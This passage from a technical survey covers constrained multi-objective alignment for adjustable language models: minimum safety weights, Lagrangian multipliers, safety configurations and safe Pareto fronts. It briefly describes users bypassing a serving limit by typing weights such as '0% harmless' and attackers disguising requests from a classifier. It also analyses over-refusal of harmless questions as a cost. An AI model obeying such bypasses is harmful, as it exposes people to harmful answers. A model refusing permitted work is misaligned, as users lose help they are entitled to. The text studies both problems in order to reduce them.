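HC-RLHF also tests one model with fixed behavior. For an adjustable model, a developer would have to run the safety test at every permitted setting, either dividing the 10% among the settings or releasing the model only if all of them pass. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that methods of this kind can certify the models they return but can't regulate a model that someone else trained. A company that downloads an adjustable model could still run the held-out test on it. If some settings failed, the company would have to block them or retrain the model.

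## Limiting the settings to a safe region

When an adjustable model fails a constraint at some settings, the simplest remedy is to forbid those settings. The *safe region* is the set of settings at which the model meets the constraint. Restricting users to this region requires no retraining, and it works for mixed experts, target scores and weight-conditioned policies. But users can then choose only among policies the model already has, and these may be worse than those on the safe Pareto front, which is the set of best trade-offs among all policies that meet the constraint.

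### Mapping the control onto the region

Suppose the safe region contains every safety weight from some minimum, w_min, up to one. The user sees a control u that runs from 0 to 1, and the software converts its position into a weight:

w = w_min + (1 − w_min) · u

If w_min is 0.73, the control's lowest position gives a safety weight of 0.73, the middle gives 0.865 and the top gives 1. Users could instead pick any weight, with the software raising those below 0.73 to 0.73, but then almost three quarters of the control's range would have no effect.

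With several soft objectives, the user chooses weights v that add up to one, and the software shrinks all of them to make room for the minimum:

w_safe = w_min + (1 − w_min) · v_safe

w_i = (1 − w_min) · v_i for each soft objective i

A request for 60% helpfulness, 30% humor and 10% safety becomes 16.2%, 8.1% and 75.7%. The weights still add up to 100%, and helpfulness still counts twice as much as humor.

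This mapping assumes that the safe region is a single range ending at a safety weight of one. In the earlier medical example, the constraint held only at weights up to about 0.40, so a minimum of 0.5 would have permitted only settings that fail. A developer who has tested a finite list of settings can avoid this assumption by offering only those that passed.

A minimum safety weight also applies to harmless prompts. With a minimum of 0.73, helpfulness gets at most 27% of the weight, so even the lowest permitted setting may cause needless refusals.

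### Choosing the minimum

A developer can find a minimum in three steps:

1. Run the model at a series of safety weights, and find the lowest one at which the model meets the constraint there and at every higher weight tested.
2. Add a margin for sampling error and for untested weights in between.
3. Run the model on new prompts, at settings across the whole permitted range.

For example, the first dangerous request from earlier could have a limit of 1% on harmful answers. With the weight varied in increments of 0.1, the rate of harmful answers is 1.8% at a weight of 0.7 and 0.25% at 0.8, so the first step gives 0.8. Adding a margin of 0.05 to the weight would lower the log-odds of a harmful answer by another 1, which cuts a small rate by more than half.

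The last step needs new prompts because the first step picks the lowest weight that passed, and that weight may have passed by luck. The confidence bounds described earlier apply to this final test. If the model fails it, the developer has to raise the minimum and test again on another set of new prompts.

The minimum safety weight sometimes follows a simple pattern. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) trained agents on people's choices between behaviors and their reasons for them. In one task, the safety reason was to stay off the grass. Across several combinations of weights, the agent performed well and safely only if the safety reason had at least as much weight as the default reason, which means at least 0.5 when there are two objectives. In tasks with more reasons, sharply lowering the weight on one objective could also affect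 another that depended on it, so a developer can't find the minimum by varying the safety weight alone.

There may also be no usable minimum weight for safety. *LexiSafe* (2026), which trains agents on recorded data, tested a plain weighted sum as a baseline, keeping the weight on speed violations at 1 while raising the weight on crashes from 10 to 5,000. Violations did not reliably fall, and no weight in that range made the baseline as safe as the paper's own method, which trains on the objectives in order of priority.

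### Why one minimum is not enough

The required weight depends on the prompt, as the two dangerous requests showed with minimums of 0.73 and 0.865 for the same 1% limit. It also depends on how the user divides the remaining weight. If the harmful answer to the first request again scores 2 on humor, against 0 for the refusal, and a share v of the soft weight goes to humor, the 1% limit requires a safety weight of at least

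(1.46 + v) / (2 + v)

The minimum is 0.73 for a user who wants only helpfulness, 0.78 for an even split and 0.82 for a user who wants only humor. The developer can require 0.82 from everyone, which needlessly reduces helpfulness for the first user, or have the software compute each user's minimum from v. The second option follows the true edge of the safe region more closely, but the developer has to measure that edge in more places.

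An update to the model can also move the edge of the safe region. With a reference model that favors the harmful answer 9 to 1, the minimum safe setting rises from 0.73 to 0.84, so the developer has to measure it again for every new version.

A minimum may not carry over between models of different sizes either. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a way to train on safety and helpfulness together, found that the smaller of its two models, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, was more sensitive to how training weighted safety. A small penalty on unsafe answers left too many of them, and a large one reduced the reward for helpfulness. Developers set this penalty during training, so it isn't a user's setting, but a developer who copied its value from another model could set it too low or too high.

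### Minimums that vary with context

A minimum that adapts to each situation could be strict for dangerous requests and lenient for harmless ones. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, suggest this for agents that choose their own weights. In their design, one network reads the agent's situation s and outputs weights, and a second, already trained network acts on them. The proposed rule is

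w_safe ≥ η(s)

where η(s) is a minimum that depends on the situation.

They suggested this rule as a way to reduce risk but did not test it. Their experiments, in small grid worlds, had no minimum, but the results illustrate why one might be useful. In a world with energy, achievement and safety objectives, they trained the weight-choosing network only to make the agent survive longer. In a sample run, the network put nearly all the weight on safety for about four steps, but later put nearly all of it on energy for several steps, leaving almost nothing for safety. It also sometimes favored energy when no batteries were left to collect. Liu and colleagues warn that such a network can exploit gaps in the acting network's training.

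For a language model, η could come from a classifier that flags dangerous prompts. Suppose the minimum is 0.9 for flagged prompts and 0.3 for all others, and the classifier misses 5% of requests like the first dangerous one. At a weight of 0.3, the ideal policy gives the harmful answer 98% of the time. A user who always chose the lowest permitted weight would then get harmful answers to about 4.9% of these requests, nearly always because the classifier missed the request. Meeting a 1% limit would require a classifier that misses at most about 1% of them. Attackers could also lower the minimum by disguising their requests from the classifier.

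*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) comes closer to a working version of such a limit. It attaches small safety modules to a base model. One module classifies the risk, and the system uses the result to set how strongly another module steers the answer toward safety. This concentrates the steering on risky requests, so performance on ordinary tasks suffers less. However, it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety.

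### Estimating the weight cautiously

To choose a minimum, someone must be able to state the constraint. In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead infer the weights from a few examples of acceptable behavior, without a specified safety threshold.

They begin with a weight-conditioned policy trained on recorded data, treating each safety cost as one more objective to weigh. This relies on strong duality, so the earlier problem of tied policies can still arise. The method then searches for weights at which the policy would probably have produced the examples. The result is a normal distribution for each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a soft objective, the method uses the mean. For a constrained objective, it uses the average of the highest part of the distribution:

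b = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α

Here α is the share of the distribution that counts, φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. If α is 1, b is the mean. The experiments on constrained tasks used α = 0.7, which adds about half a standard deviation to the mean.

Finally, the method rescales the weights to add up to one, which removes part of this margin. Suppose the estimated safety weight is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the helpfulness weight is 0.4. The cautious estimate of the safety weight is 0.65, but rescaling lowers it to 0.62. With α at 0.1, the final weight would be 0.66.

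Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In eight tasks, a ball, car, drone or ant had to run or circle while avoiding risky areas. In four others, a robot had two soft objectives and a speed limit. Each set of examples contained 128 recorded steps by default. For the tasks with two soft objectives, they reported the highest cost across the soft preferences tested at each threshold, which is stricter than an average.

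One version of the method performed nearly as well as a competing method that was given the true thresholds. Lin and colleagues report "few constraint violations" and plot the costs, but they don't give a violation rate. A second version, built on a different type of policy, did poorly on the eight tasks. More cautious estimates reduced violations, and sufficiently cautious ones eliminated them in the tasks where Lin and colleagues varied α.

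The margin accounts for uncertainty about which weights match the examples, but not for the possibility that the policy behaves badly at those weights, so the developer still has to test the policy. More examples reduce the standard deviation, and therefore the margin, even if the policy is no more reliable.

### Where the limit is enforced

A limit in the serving software works only if every setting passes through that software. If the model takes its reward weights as text, a user can try to bypass the limit by typing "0% harmless" in a message. Whether the model then follows the software's weights or the user's depends on its training.

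The developer could build the mapping into training instead. The prompt would state the position u, while the reward would use w = w_min + (1 − w_min)u. A model trained this way learns that "0% harmless" still means a safety weight of w_min, so a user can't get below the minimum by typing the lowest ordinary value. With a minimum of 0.73, a true safety weight of zero corresponds to a position of −270%. Training would not include such a position, so the model's behavior there is unknown until it is tested.

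A model trained only on permitted settings might treat a forbidden weight like the nearest permitted one, or it might extrapolate from the permitted ones and become less safe. The second possibility is realistic, because Lee and colleagues' model followed weights on pairs of objectives it had never trained on. A developer should test some forbidden settings in case a user finds a way to enter them.

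Publishing the model removes the software's limit altogether, for a weight-conditioned policy as much as for a set of experts.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) lets the company that deploys a model switch individual safety policies on or off, such as those on privacy, misinformation or sexual content. A separate network takes the active policies as input and generates an adapter, which changes the model's behavior without adding text to the prompt. With all policies on, 97.6% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a held-out set of harmful requests were safe, compared with 80.0% for the base model and 93.6% when the policies were written in the prompt.

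They also measured safety with the relevant policy switched off, after only the first stage of training, and found 90.9% on the same requests and 86.8% on a second set. They count a lower figure as better because it means the switch works. Some categories, such as violence, stayed fairly safe even with their policies off, because the base model already refused those requests. Users can't switch policies on or off by typing in the chat, but the deploying company can switch them all off, leaving only the base model's own protection.

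### Letting an authorized party move the limit

There is a serious case against setting the same limit for everyone. A game studio may need violent dialogue that would be out of place in a children's app, and a prosecutor may need to discuss why an attacker chose victims of a particular race. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) argue in *Controllable Safety Alignment* that a single standard is too restrictive for such users, and that retraining a model for each of them costs too much. They propose *safety configurations*, plain-language descriptions of what a model may and may not produce. One for a game studio allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs.

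In this framework, only authorized people, such as an organization's safety experts, may submit a configuration. The model's provider reviews it, changes it if necessary and places it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. End users get the model with that configuration in place and never have direct access to the adjustable version.

The CoSAlign training method gives each answer an error score. An answer gets 0.1 for each kind of risky content the configuration allows, 3 for each kind it forbids, and 1 if it fails to address the request. Refusing therefore adds less error than giving forbidden content, but more than using allowed content to help. The model is then trained on pairs of answers, and the preferred answer never contains forbidden content, however helpful the other one is. This is closer to a constraint than a weighted sum is, although it doesn't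 guarantee that the trained model complies.

Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 3,200 prompts under eight configurations, three of which covered kinds of risk left out of training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was helpful and whether it was safe under its configuration.

| Method | Helpful and safe, familiar configurations | Helpful but unsafe, familiar | Helpful and safe, new configurations | Helpful but unsafe, new |
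|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign, first training stage only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| CoSAlign | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSAlign, filtering its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

CoSAlign made the model far more useful under each configuration, but it also more than doubled the share of helpful answers that broke the rules. The paper's main measure, the CoSA-Score, nearly doubled on familiar configurations, from 0.217 to 0.408. The score multiplies each answer's helpfulness by 1 if the answer is safe and by −1 if it isn't, then combines the results, so many good answers can offset a few forbidden ones. A developer with a hard limit should therefore check the unsafe share directly.

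In the last row of the table, a separate check replaces any of the main model's answers judged unsafe with a refusal. This halved the share of unsafe answers on new configurations, but also removed some helpful answers. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) studies models built for this kind of check and tests them on written policies that can contradict the ones they trained on. Such a checker has to follow the current configuration even when it conflicts with what the checker learned to consider unsafe.

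Wording a rule more strictly doesn't always produce stricter judgments. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) had a language model write versions of a rule that forbade more or fewer kinds of content. The share of unsafe answers that a classifier detected did not change steadily with the intended strictness. For training, they kept a pair of rules only if they were statistically confident that the stricter one caught over 95% of what the looser one caught. When they checked 100 of these pairs by hand, they agreed with the intended order in only 85%.

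Deleting a rule had a smaller effect than explicitly permitting the content. A reward model flagged 84.3% of answers that broke a particular rule. Deleting the rule lowered this rate by 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. A reviewer therefore can't judge a configuration only by reading it and should also test the model with it.

Jiang and colleagues also used their reward model to train a separate language model for each configuration, so end users have no setting to change. For the game studio, the resulting model scored 0.797 on safety and 4.72 out of 5 on helpfulness. A model trained with plain Llama 3.1 as the safety judge scored 0.869 on safety and 3.59 on helpfulness. Jiang and colleagues consider their model the better balance, which is reasonable if the studio is willing to trade some safety for helpfulness. If the studio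 required a safety score of at least 0.85, only the model trained with plain Llama 3.1 as the judge would pass.

The provider could set a minimum that nobody may lower, a company could choose a higher one for its own users, and those users could adjust the control above that. *Beyond Static Alignment* applies this idea to written policies. Its model, PACT, first checks each request against a global policy covering the most serious risks, such as child exploitation and biological weapons. If the request falls under that policy, the model refuses or redirects, even if the company's policy would allow the request. Otherwise, it follows the company's policy. The training data paired attempts to permit a global risk with refusals.

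When a request triggered the global policy, 99.4% of PACT's answers were safe on the paper's own test and 83.3% were safe on CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts written by Zhang's team. About 7% of requests triggered the policy, which would be about a dozen on CoSApien, so the lower figure may reflect just two unsafe answers. PACT also followed companies' policies better than the other models did on the paper's own test.

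PACT enforces its global policy through learned behavior, although the paper calls the policy non-overridable. The policy can apply only after the model recognizes the risk, and a wrong label early in the model's reasoning leads to a wrong action later. The paper acknowledges that attackers could try to cause such mistakes, and recommends that organizations audit their custom policies and allow risky content only under institutional oversight.

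## Enforcing the constraint at every setting

Blocking unsafe settings leaves them in the model. The other remedy removes safety from the reward weights users can adjust, so no setting can give it a weight of zero. Users divide the weight among only the soft objectives, such as helpfulness and humor, and training keeps the safety score at or above its threshold however they divide it.

### From Safe RLHF to weighted soft objectives

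To their knowledge, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were the first to combine RLHF with an explicit safety constraint, in *Safe RLHF*. They asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a detailed reply to a dangerous question could rank high for helpfulness but low for harmlessness. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with positive costs for unsafe answers and negative costs for safe ones.

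They first wrote the constraint for every response the model might give. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they replaced it with

average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a margin that the developer chooses. A larger d forces the average further below zero. Training alternates between two updates. One makes the model more helpful while charging it λ for each unit of cost, and the other raises λ if the average cost plus d is above zero and lowers it otherwise. They ran the whole process three times on Alpaca-7B, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful. But it has only one soft objective, so users have nothing to adjust.

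*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) maximizes one primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. Its method, MOPO, learns directly from people's choices between answers, so each minimum is a win rate. With a harmlessness threshold of 0.6, for example, the model's answers must win at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons against answers from another model. This avoids the problem of reward scales without a meaningful zero. But a win rate depends on the opponent, so a model could meet the threshold against a very harmful model and still often give harmful answers.

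MOPO also allows for estimation errors. An error in the primary objective matters little if the answers still rank in the right order, whereas a constraint depends on the estimated value itself. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore reweight the data, within a set limit, toward examples that make the model look worse on the constrained objective, and require even this pessimistic estimate of the win rate to meet the threshold. MOPO takes no preference weights from users, partly because it is hard to say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means in practice. The thresholds determine the compromise instead, and the developer has to choose them well for the result to lie on the Pareto front.

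Li, Ju and Shroff, whose setup appeared earlier, combine user weights with constraints:

maximize the average of w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to average R_safe ≥ 0

The weights w₁ to wₖ cover only the soft objectives and add up to one. R_safe is the safety score minus its threshold, so zero is the minimum. Several constraints can be present at once, each with its own multiplier. For one choice of weights, training repeats two steps:

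1. Update the model to raise w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ + λR_safe, less the KL penalty.
2. Estimate the average R_safe from the model's answers, and replace λ with max(0, λ − η · average R_safe), where η is a step size.

If the model is below the threshold, the average is negative and λ rises. This method is *primal-dual* because it updates the policy and the multiplier in turn.

The loop may never settle. In a small example from Li, Ju and Shroff, a model chooses between two answers and may give the less safe one at most 30% of the time, the same rate as the reference model. With β at 0.05, the correct multiplier λ is 1. By the formula for the best policy, a λ of 0.9 would raise the less safe answer to 76%, and a λ of 1.1 would lower it to about 5%. Small errors in λ produce large violations or overcorrections, and with big steps the ordinary loop kept swinging between them. This matters because developers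 release the last model from a training run, not an average of the models along the way.

Their *optimistic* version moves λ along 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, where gₜ is the latest estimate of the direction in which λ should move, so each step extrapolates from the last two estimates. It converged on the small example. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last policy approaches the constrained optimum when training can choose any policy, and that a neural network gets close to it, with a gap that depends on approximation errors. When they trained Alpaca-7B with deliberately large steps, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version became less safe. That experiment had one reward and one safety score, so it didn't test different user weights.

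### The multiplier depends on the weights

The theorem covers one set of weights at a time, and each set needs its own multiplier. Take the first dangerous request from earlier, where β is 0.1 and the reference model finds the harmful answer and the refusal equally likely. The harmful answer scores 1 on helpfulness and 2 on humor, the refusal scores 0 on both, and the refusal is one point safer. If a user puts a share v of the soft weight on humor and the rest on helpfulness, the harmful answer's soft reward is 1 + v, and

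log-odds of harm = (1 + v − λ) / 0.1

Keeping harm at 1% requires λ to be about 1.46 + v.

| Share of weight on humor | Multiplier needed | Harm if λ stays at 1.46 | Harm if λ stays at 2.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46 | 1% | 0.00005% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 60% | 0.007% |
| 1 | 2.46 | 99.6% | 1% |

If a developer finds the multiplier λ for helpfulness alone and then lets users change the weights, harm reaches 99.6% at the other end of the range. Using the highest multiplier at all three settings keeps each within the limit, because raising λ with the other weights fixed never lowers the best policy's average safety score.

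But the highest multiplier makes the model overcautious for everyone else. Suppose a useful answer to a harmless chemistry question scores 1 on helpfulness and a refusal scores 0, but the safety model wrongly scores the answer half a point below the refusal. For a user who wants only helpfulness, the model answers 94% of the time at a multiplier of 1.46 but only 9% at 2.46.

### One average over all settings

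Running the loop separately for each weighting loses the convenience of a single adjustable model. A weight-conditioned policy can learn all the weightings in one run. The simplest way to constrain it is to draw weights at random and require the average safety score across the draws to meet the threshold.

This average can hide a failing setting. If the rate of harmful answers is 0.2% at nine settings and 8% at the tenth, the average is (9 × 0.2% + 8%) / 10 = 0.98%, which is within a 1% limit. A user who picks the tenth setting gets harmful answers at eight times the permitted rate. The average also depends on how often each setting comes up in training. If the worst setting made up only 2% of the draws and the rate elsewhere stayed at 0.2%, its rate could reach 40% before the average exceeded the limit.

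Good training makes such a pattern likely. An averaged constraint applies the same penalty per unit of harm at every setting, so the best policy allows harm where it most improves the soft objectives. For the dangerous request, suppose the share of weight on humor takes eleven equally common values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A single multiplier of about 2.26 brings the average harm to 1%. Harm is then 6.8% with all the weight on humor, 2.6% with 90% on humor, and about 0.0003% with all the weight on helpfulness. The two settings with the most weight on humor exceed the limit even though training has solved the problem exactly as stated.

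A developer can fix this by giving each setting its own constraint and multiplier:

λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ + η · (harm at setting i − limit) )

In the example, the multiplier for the all-humor setting rises from 2.26 to 2.46, and the one for the all-helpfulness setting falls to 1.46. A continuous range of weights has infinitely many settings, so the developer can't store a separate multiplier for each. A small network could instead take the weights as input and output a multiplier. The developer could also divide the range into bands with one multiplier each, but a band could then meet the constraint on average while some settings in it fail. Either way, training has to sample every part of the range often enough to correct its multiplier.

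Another option is to constrain the worst setting:

maximum over all weightings of harm ≤ limit

This is equivalent to a constraint at every setting, but training can enforce it by repeatedly finding the setting with the most harm and raising the penalty for harm there. The search resembles the adversary in MAESTRO, except that it looks for the lowest safety score instead of the lowest weighted score. Which setting measures worst depends partly on chance. A setting with a true harm rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 100, which would put its measured rate at or above a 1% limit. With small samples, much of the correction would therefore go to settings that don't need it.

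It also helps to average only the amount by which each setting's harm rate exceeds the limit, counting settings at or below the limit as zero, so that safe settings can't make up for an unsafe one. The requirement is then an average of zero. In the example with ten settings, nine contribute nothing and the tenth contributes seven percentage points, so the average is 0.7 points and the model fails.

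Changing the weights can't make a feasible threshold infeasible, because the weights appear only in the objective. If one policy meets the threshold, a conditioned model could give that policy's answers at every setting. Such a model would be safe but not adjustable, so researchers also need to measure how much choice remains among the safe policies.

### The safe Pareto front

*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) extends the Pareto front to problems with constraints. A safe policy is on the safe Pareto front if no other safe policy dominates it on the soft objectives, even if an unsafe policy does.

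One might expect to find this front by training without a constraint and deleting the unsafe policies afterward. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this generally fails. Suppose the harmlessness threshold is 5 and four policies are available:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Humor | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 6 |
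| Z | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 9 |

X beats the other three on both soft objectives, helpfulness and humor, so it is the only point on the ordinary Pareto front. But X is unsafe, and removing it leaves that front empty. The safe Pareto front consists of Y and Z, which are not on the ordinary front.

The problem arises because the front did not include harmlessness as an objective. With harmlessness as a third objective, all four policies are on the front, and deleting X leaves Y, Z and Q. Comparing these three on helpfulness and humor then removes Q. Apart from ties, this works in general, because any policy that dominated Y on all three objectives would be at least as harmless as Y, and therefore also safe.

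Restricting an adjustable model to a safe region relies on this argument, which requires the model to cover the whole front for all three objectives. A real model covers only part of it. In the earlier example, with settings a tenth apart and a 1% limit on harm, the developer had to choose a setting with 0.25% harm, four times stricter than necessary. Training under the constraint can aim for exactly 1%, where the soft objectives usually do best.

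### Staying safe while learning

Li, Shu and colleagues propose algorithms for an agent that acts in an unfamiliar environment and has to keep its expected cost below a limit. The algorithms find policies close to the safe Pareto front. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance, the final policy and every policy the agent runs while learning meet the limit.

The main results assume that the developer already has one strictly safe policy and knows its cost. Li, Shu and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller in the case of a self-driving car. In each round, the algorithm proposes a new policy from optimistic estimates of the rewards, which encourages exploration. It then computes a pessimistic upper bound U on the new policy's cost. If U is above the limit τ, the agent runs the known safe policy, which has cost γ, with probability

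ψ = (U − τ) / (U − γ)

and otherwise runs the new one. If the limit is 1, the safe policy costs 0.2 and the new policy might cost as much as 1.4, then ψ is 0.4/1.2, or one third. Even in the worst case, the expected cost is 2/3 × 1.4 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 1. As the agent gathers data, U gets closer to the true cost and the safe policy becomes less necessary.

"Zero violation" here means that no policy exceeds its limit on expected cost. In the example, two episodes in three could still have an expected cost of 1.4. The paper also has a version with limits on single time steps, but those limits also apply to expected cost.

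The first algorithm, CSTRL, learns a policy for one set of weights, so a new set requires more exploration. The second, PF-CSTRL, explores once without any weights, favoring situations it has little data about, and can then compute a policy for whatever weights a user chooses later. An adjustable model needs this because its safety limit stays the same whatever the weights are. Both algorithms combine the weighted objectives into a single score using a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function, which measures how far each objective falls short of the best score any safe policy achieves on it. Li, Shu and colleagues prove that as the weights vary over all positive values, the best policies for this score make up the entire safe Pareto front. PF-CSTRL's distance from the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/√K, where T is the number of exploration episodes and K is the number of planning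 steps.

If the developer has a safe policy but doesn't know its cost, the agent can run it repeatedly to estimate that cost. With a single-step limit, a margin of 0.1 below that limit, a million episodes in total and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula allows up to about 14,600 episodes for the estimate. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple that number. If the developer has no safe policy, the agent must first find one, and it may break the limit while it does. The total violation in that case stays within a bound that doesn't grow with further training.

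These guarantees hold only for a finite, and in practice small, number of situations and actions. The error bound grows with the number of situations, and for a language model every possible stretch of text is a different situation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible sequences of three tokens. A model that refuses everything could serve as the known safe policy, but mixing it in with probability one third would mean refusing a third of all requests at random, including harmless ones.

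### Results from constrained control

Neural networks can handle larger control problems, though with weaker guarantees. Gu and colleagues use a method that needs no multiplier. If all constraints approximately hold, it improves the objectives with an update that limits conflicts between them. If a constraint fails, it updates the policy only to repair that constraint. For small tabular problems, they prove that the method converges and that constraint violations stay within a limit. On simulated robots, it balanced reward and safety better than two earlier methods.

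Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single weight-conditioned policy. For each sampled weighting separately, their method, CoMOGA, looks for the smallest update that improves every objective in proportion to its weight and satisfies every constraint. It then trains the shared network to imitate the updated policies. Satisfying the constraints at some weightings therefore can't offset an update that violates them at another, although the shared network may still violate a constraint if it imitates an updated policy poorly.

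Kim, Hong and colleagues tested CoMOGA on two-legged and four-legged robots that had to follow speed commands and save energy, under constraints on balance, body height and the timing of footsteps. They also tested it on four navigation tasks where robots had to avoid collisions. CoMOGA met every constraint in all six tasks and had the largest hypervolume, measured here so that larger is better. Two of the three baselines violated a constraint in at least one navigation task. They warn that CoMOGA may cover only a narrow part of the safe Pareto front, because it avoids any update that makes an objective worse, and moving along the front requires such updates.

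Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, count how many weight settings meet the constraint, which is more informative than an average. Their policy controls the engine of a simulated hybrid truck and balances six objectives, including reducing fuel use, battery wear and exhaust emissions, according to the weights it receives. The battery must be between 54.8% and 55.2% full at the end of each trip. They tested 32 weight settings on six driving routes and compared the policy with another weight-conditioned policy that handled the constraint the same way but used a more standard training algorithm. The table gives the average number of settings, out of 32, that met the constraint over ten training runs.

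| Route | Their method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty test cycle | 23.2 | 15.9 |
| Recorded route 1 | 31.7 | 27.9 |
| Highway cycle | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| Recorded route 2 | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| Monitoring cycle, not used in training | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Recorded route 3, not used in training | 26.7 | 5.1 |

Rownak and colleagues found that, on average, about nine of 32 weightings missed the target on the heavy-duty cycle, though none fell more than 0.2 percentage points outside the permitted range. In the run they show in detail, all 32 met the constraint on all six routes, but the averages are a better guide.

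The baseline's collapse on the last route was not visible during training. Near the end of training, 99.9% of its trips met the constraint, compared with 99.7% for the better method. But both policies chose their actions partly at random during training, and in the final test they always took their preferred action. Rownak and colleagues prove that removing the randomness can increase the constraint violation, by an amount that depends on how random the actions were and how sharply the outcome curves as the actions change.

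The same can happen to a language model. Suppose it gives harmful answers 60% of the time on 1.5% of prompts and never on the rest. With sampling, 0.9% of its answers are harmful, which meets a 1% limit. If the model always gives its most likely answer, and that answer is harmful on those prompts, the rate rises to 1.5%. A developer should therefore train and test the model with the decoding method that users will get.

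The truck experiments also exposed a problem with multipliers that can fall to zero. When the sampled trips met the constraint for long enough, the multiplier shrank to between 2% and 11% of its starting value, and the final policy drifted out of the permitted range. Rownak and colleagues added a minimum for the multiplier. They prove that if this minimum exceeds a certain threshold, the best policy for the penalized objective meets the constraint exactly. The threshold depends on the weights, so a single minimum for all users would have to exceed the highest threshold among them.

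Each route has a single multiplier, shared by all weightings. The multiplier rises by 3% after an update with any violation and falls by 1% after an update without one, so it stays roughly level when about one update in four has a violation. A weighting that comes up in less than about a quarter of updates could therefore keep violating the constraint without raising the multiplier over time.

### Constraints on prompts and tokens

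Even a constraint at every setting can hide failures on individual prompts if it applies only to the average. Peng and colleagues address this by changing the cost before averaging it. If C(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x, with zero as the boundary, they penalize

max( C(x, y), 0 )

A safe answer contributes zero however safe it is, so it can't cancel out an unsafe one. Their earlier two-prompt example, which passed on the ordinary average, now fails. The rectified average is zero exactly when the model never gives an answer with a positive cost, so requiring it to be zero restores, in principle, the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues had relaxed.

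In the last steps of fine-tuning, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF's averaged constraint, compared with only a few under the rectified penalty. Some unsafe answers are expected to remain because the rectified average can't go below zero, so Slater's condition fails, and under a KL penalty no finite multiplier can remove every unsafe answer that the reference model might give.

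*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. This accounts for rare, very harmful answers, which an average can hide.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and enforces thresholds as it writes. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) calls this satisficing, meaning that some objectives only have to be good enough. For each possible next token, the method uses an estimate of the score that the finished answer would get on every objective. It then maximizes the primary objective subject to

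expected score on objective i ≥ βᵢ

for each secondary objective, where βᵢ is a threshold set in advance. (These thresholds have nothing to do with the KL penalty's β.) Unlike an average over prompts, this applies to each answer in progress, so a safe reply to one user can't compensate for a harmful reply to another. But the estimates must predict the end of an answer from its beginning, and an error early on can lead the model into text from which no continuation meets the threshold.

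The Lagrangian method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, called LARA, also keeps the model frozen and balances reward against cost during decoding. This could suit adjustable models well, because when a user changes the soft weights, the software would only have to find a new multiplier instead of retraining the model. It could also store multipliers for settings the developer has tested. As with other decoding methods, the protection disappears if someone runs the underlying model without LARA.

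### What the constraint costs

Refusing is often the easiest way to meet a safety constraint. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can be safe but useless, so they also maximize helpfulness. Even so, in the comparison with preference vectors, the model trained with Safe RLHF refused about a fifth of harmless questions.

An adjustable model can also refuse some users more often than others. Splitting the soft weight evenly between helpfulness and humor requires a multiplier of 1.96 on the dangerous request. If the useful answer to the chemistry question isn't funny, its soft reward at this setting is only 0.5, and the safety model's mistaken half point subtracts 0.98. The model answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 94% for a user who wants only helpfulness. Both users get the same 1% limit on harm, but asking for some humor makes the model almost always refuse a harmless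 question. The developer could add a second constraint that limits refusals of harmless prompts at every setting.

The two constraints may then be impossible to meet together. Suppose the model cannot distinguish 4% of dangerous requests from 4% of harmless ones. If it refuses these requests, it refuses at least 4% of harmless prompts, and if it answers them, it helps with at least 4% of dangerous ones. If it refuses half of them, each rate is at least 2%. No policy keeps both rates below 1%, and a training loop that enforces both limits will push both multipliers up without end. Changing the users' weights would not help, so the developer has to relax a threshold or improve the model's ability to tell the requests apart.

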